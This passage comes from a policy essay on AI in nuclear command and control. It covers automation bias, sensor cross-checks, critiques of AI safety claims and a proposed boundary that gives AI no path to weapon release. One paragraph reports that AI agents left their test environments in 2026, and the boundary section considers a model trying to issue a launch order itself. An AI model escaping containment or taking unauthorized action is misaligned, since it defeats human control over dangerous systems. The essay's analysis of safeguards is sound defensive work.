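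That expectation looks less secure now that the Pentagon runs leading commercial models on classified networks. The models have also improved greatly, which strengthens the case for using them to sort data. Scharre and Depp, who saw both opportunities and risks in 2024, returned to the question in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) as AI spread through military systems.

The main worry about a better warning system is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to overlook problems it has not flagged. Let $f$ be the number of convincing false warnings that reach the president in a year, and $a$ the chance that the president acts on one. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is roughly

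$$R = f \times a.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false warning arrives every ten years and the president has a one in 1,000 chance of acting on it. The risk is then one in 10,000 a year. If AI makes false warnings ten times rarer, but its good record makes the president twenty times more likely to act on one, the risk doubles to one in 5,000 a year.

The bias may not be that strong, and nobody has measured either quantity. But the calculation shows why a lower false-alarm rate is not enough to establish that AI makes nuclear war less likely. That would also require evidence of how people respond to the remaining alarms.

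AI could also undermine the cross-check between warning sensors. US warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If the same model interprets both, one mistake could affect both readings. Two stronglinks with a shared weakness pose the same problem. The remedy is similar and involves keeping at least one route from sensor to officer that does not pass through the model.

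### The case for keeping it out

The simplest argument against AI in warning and advice is that a detection system can recognize a missile without understanding why somebody launched it. Engineers can test software on the many peacetime missile and space launches, but they have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Judging whether a launch is a threat also requires knowledge of the political situation, which Agahi notes AI may lack.

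*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, argues that if AI speeds up a crisis, people may have to rely on it to keep up. The time AI saves would then not give the president longer to reflect. The organization wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular independent reviews of where AI has entered its nuclear systems, including intelligence and cyber operations, but it does not propose a complete ban.

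A complete ban on AI would be hard to define because warning systems already contain so much automation, and it would remove tools that catch faulty sensors. Setting different rules for different tasks is more reasonable. A program that flags a suspicious sensor gives officers a reason to doubt an alarm. If a program instead combines all the evidence into a single attack assessment, officers may not have time to examine how it reached that conclusion.

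Using AI to question warnings could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. But a country with missile submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after waiting, and it could not recall missiles launched by mistake. For such a country, a mistaken launch is usually worse than dismissing a real attack, which favors using AI to question warnings before using it to confirm them.

### How safe is safe enough?

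Safety engineers object instead to the quality of the evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance, and that this could let weak systems into military use.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished the technical task of estimating a risk from the public decision about how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West see no agreed limit on acceptable risk for AI, so the companies that build the models end up choosing one. Claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" have no number attached, and terms such as "catastrophe" have no precise meaning.

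They object to testing models on general tasks. They point out that aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft rather than flight in general, so a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can support military command. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

Walske's accident limit can be compared with safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for industrial protection systems. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Walske's limit is ten to a hundred times stricter, although it applies to a different kind of failure.

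Engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that warning software meets the less demanding end of that level, a failure rate of one in 10,000. The same rule applies to burning warheads, but software is much easier to test because a computer can run 30,000 simulated attacks and false alarms without destroying anything. However, the result would apply only to real crises that resemble the simulations, and engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they replaced the model.

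Walske's limits support part of this complaint, because they came from outside the laboratories that had to meet them. They are a weaker example of democratic debate, because a single letter set them. The Drell panel's doubts about the limits also showed that a numerical limit does not guarantee good evidence.

Khlaaf and Myers West were too quick to dismiss concerns about what AI systems might do on their own as speculative. Unauthorized action became a practical hazard in 2026, when AI agents left their test environments. A safety case for AI in NC3 now has to cover it along with the ordinary failures Khlaaf and Myers West emphasize.

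### A boundary with no path to release

One proposal, which combines parts of these positions, would let AI help with warning, planning and maintenance but keep it outside a defined boundary, with no way to release a weapon. The idea resembles Sandia's exclusion region, and the three safeguards in section 1638 are a sensible start on deciding what belongs inside the boundary. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for this kind of step to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

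For the boundary to mean anything, independent reviewers would have to check at least five things:

1. **What counts as AI.** If the definition is too broad, it covers software that has worked in nuclear systems for decades. If it is too narrow, a contractor can avoid the rule by describing a model as data analysis.

2. **Every connection.** The list has to include maintenance laptops, software updates and security tools as well as permanent cables. Gillibrand's bill, for example, says that its bans should not prevent the use of AI for cybersecurity on weapons systems and military networks. That is a reasonable exception, but an AI tool with permission to change software on a launch network would be inside the boundary even if it had no role in nuclear decisions.

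3. **Who can produce a valid signal.** No AI system outside the boundary should be able to obtain launch codes, create an order that crews would accept as genuine or supply the pattern for the stronglink that responds to human intent.

4. **Where the code came from.** Programmers now use AI to write a great deal of software. Code that a model wrote outside the boundary can end up running inside it, so the independent cross-check has to apply to that code too.

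5. **What happens without the AI.** Officers need to practice producing a warning assessment with the AI turned off. If they can no longer do it, they cannot reject the AI's assessment either.

Reviewers could do most of these checks using drawings, access records and tests, if they could enter the facilities and see the documents. The dispute over access at Pantex shows that they may not be allowed to. A boundary that passed them would offer real protection against a model that malfunctioned or tried to send an order itself.

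The president's briefing would still cross the exclusion region's boundary. A one-way link cannot help, since warning systems are meant to influence the president's decision. Reviewers would have to examine how people use the information, for instance by inserting convincing false warnings into exercises and recording how often officers challenge them. Each briefing could also state which conclusions came from AI and whether a separate source supports them.

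Governments can reduce the danger further by changing what they must do when they receive a warning. If a president can wait for confirmation that nuclear explosions have occurred, officials have time to discover that an alarm is false. Waiting requires forces and communications that would survive an attack, and plans that do not press the president to launch before the first missile lands.
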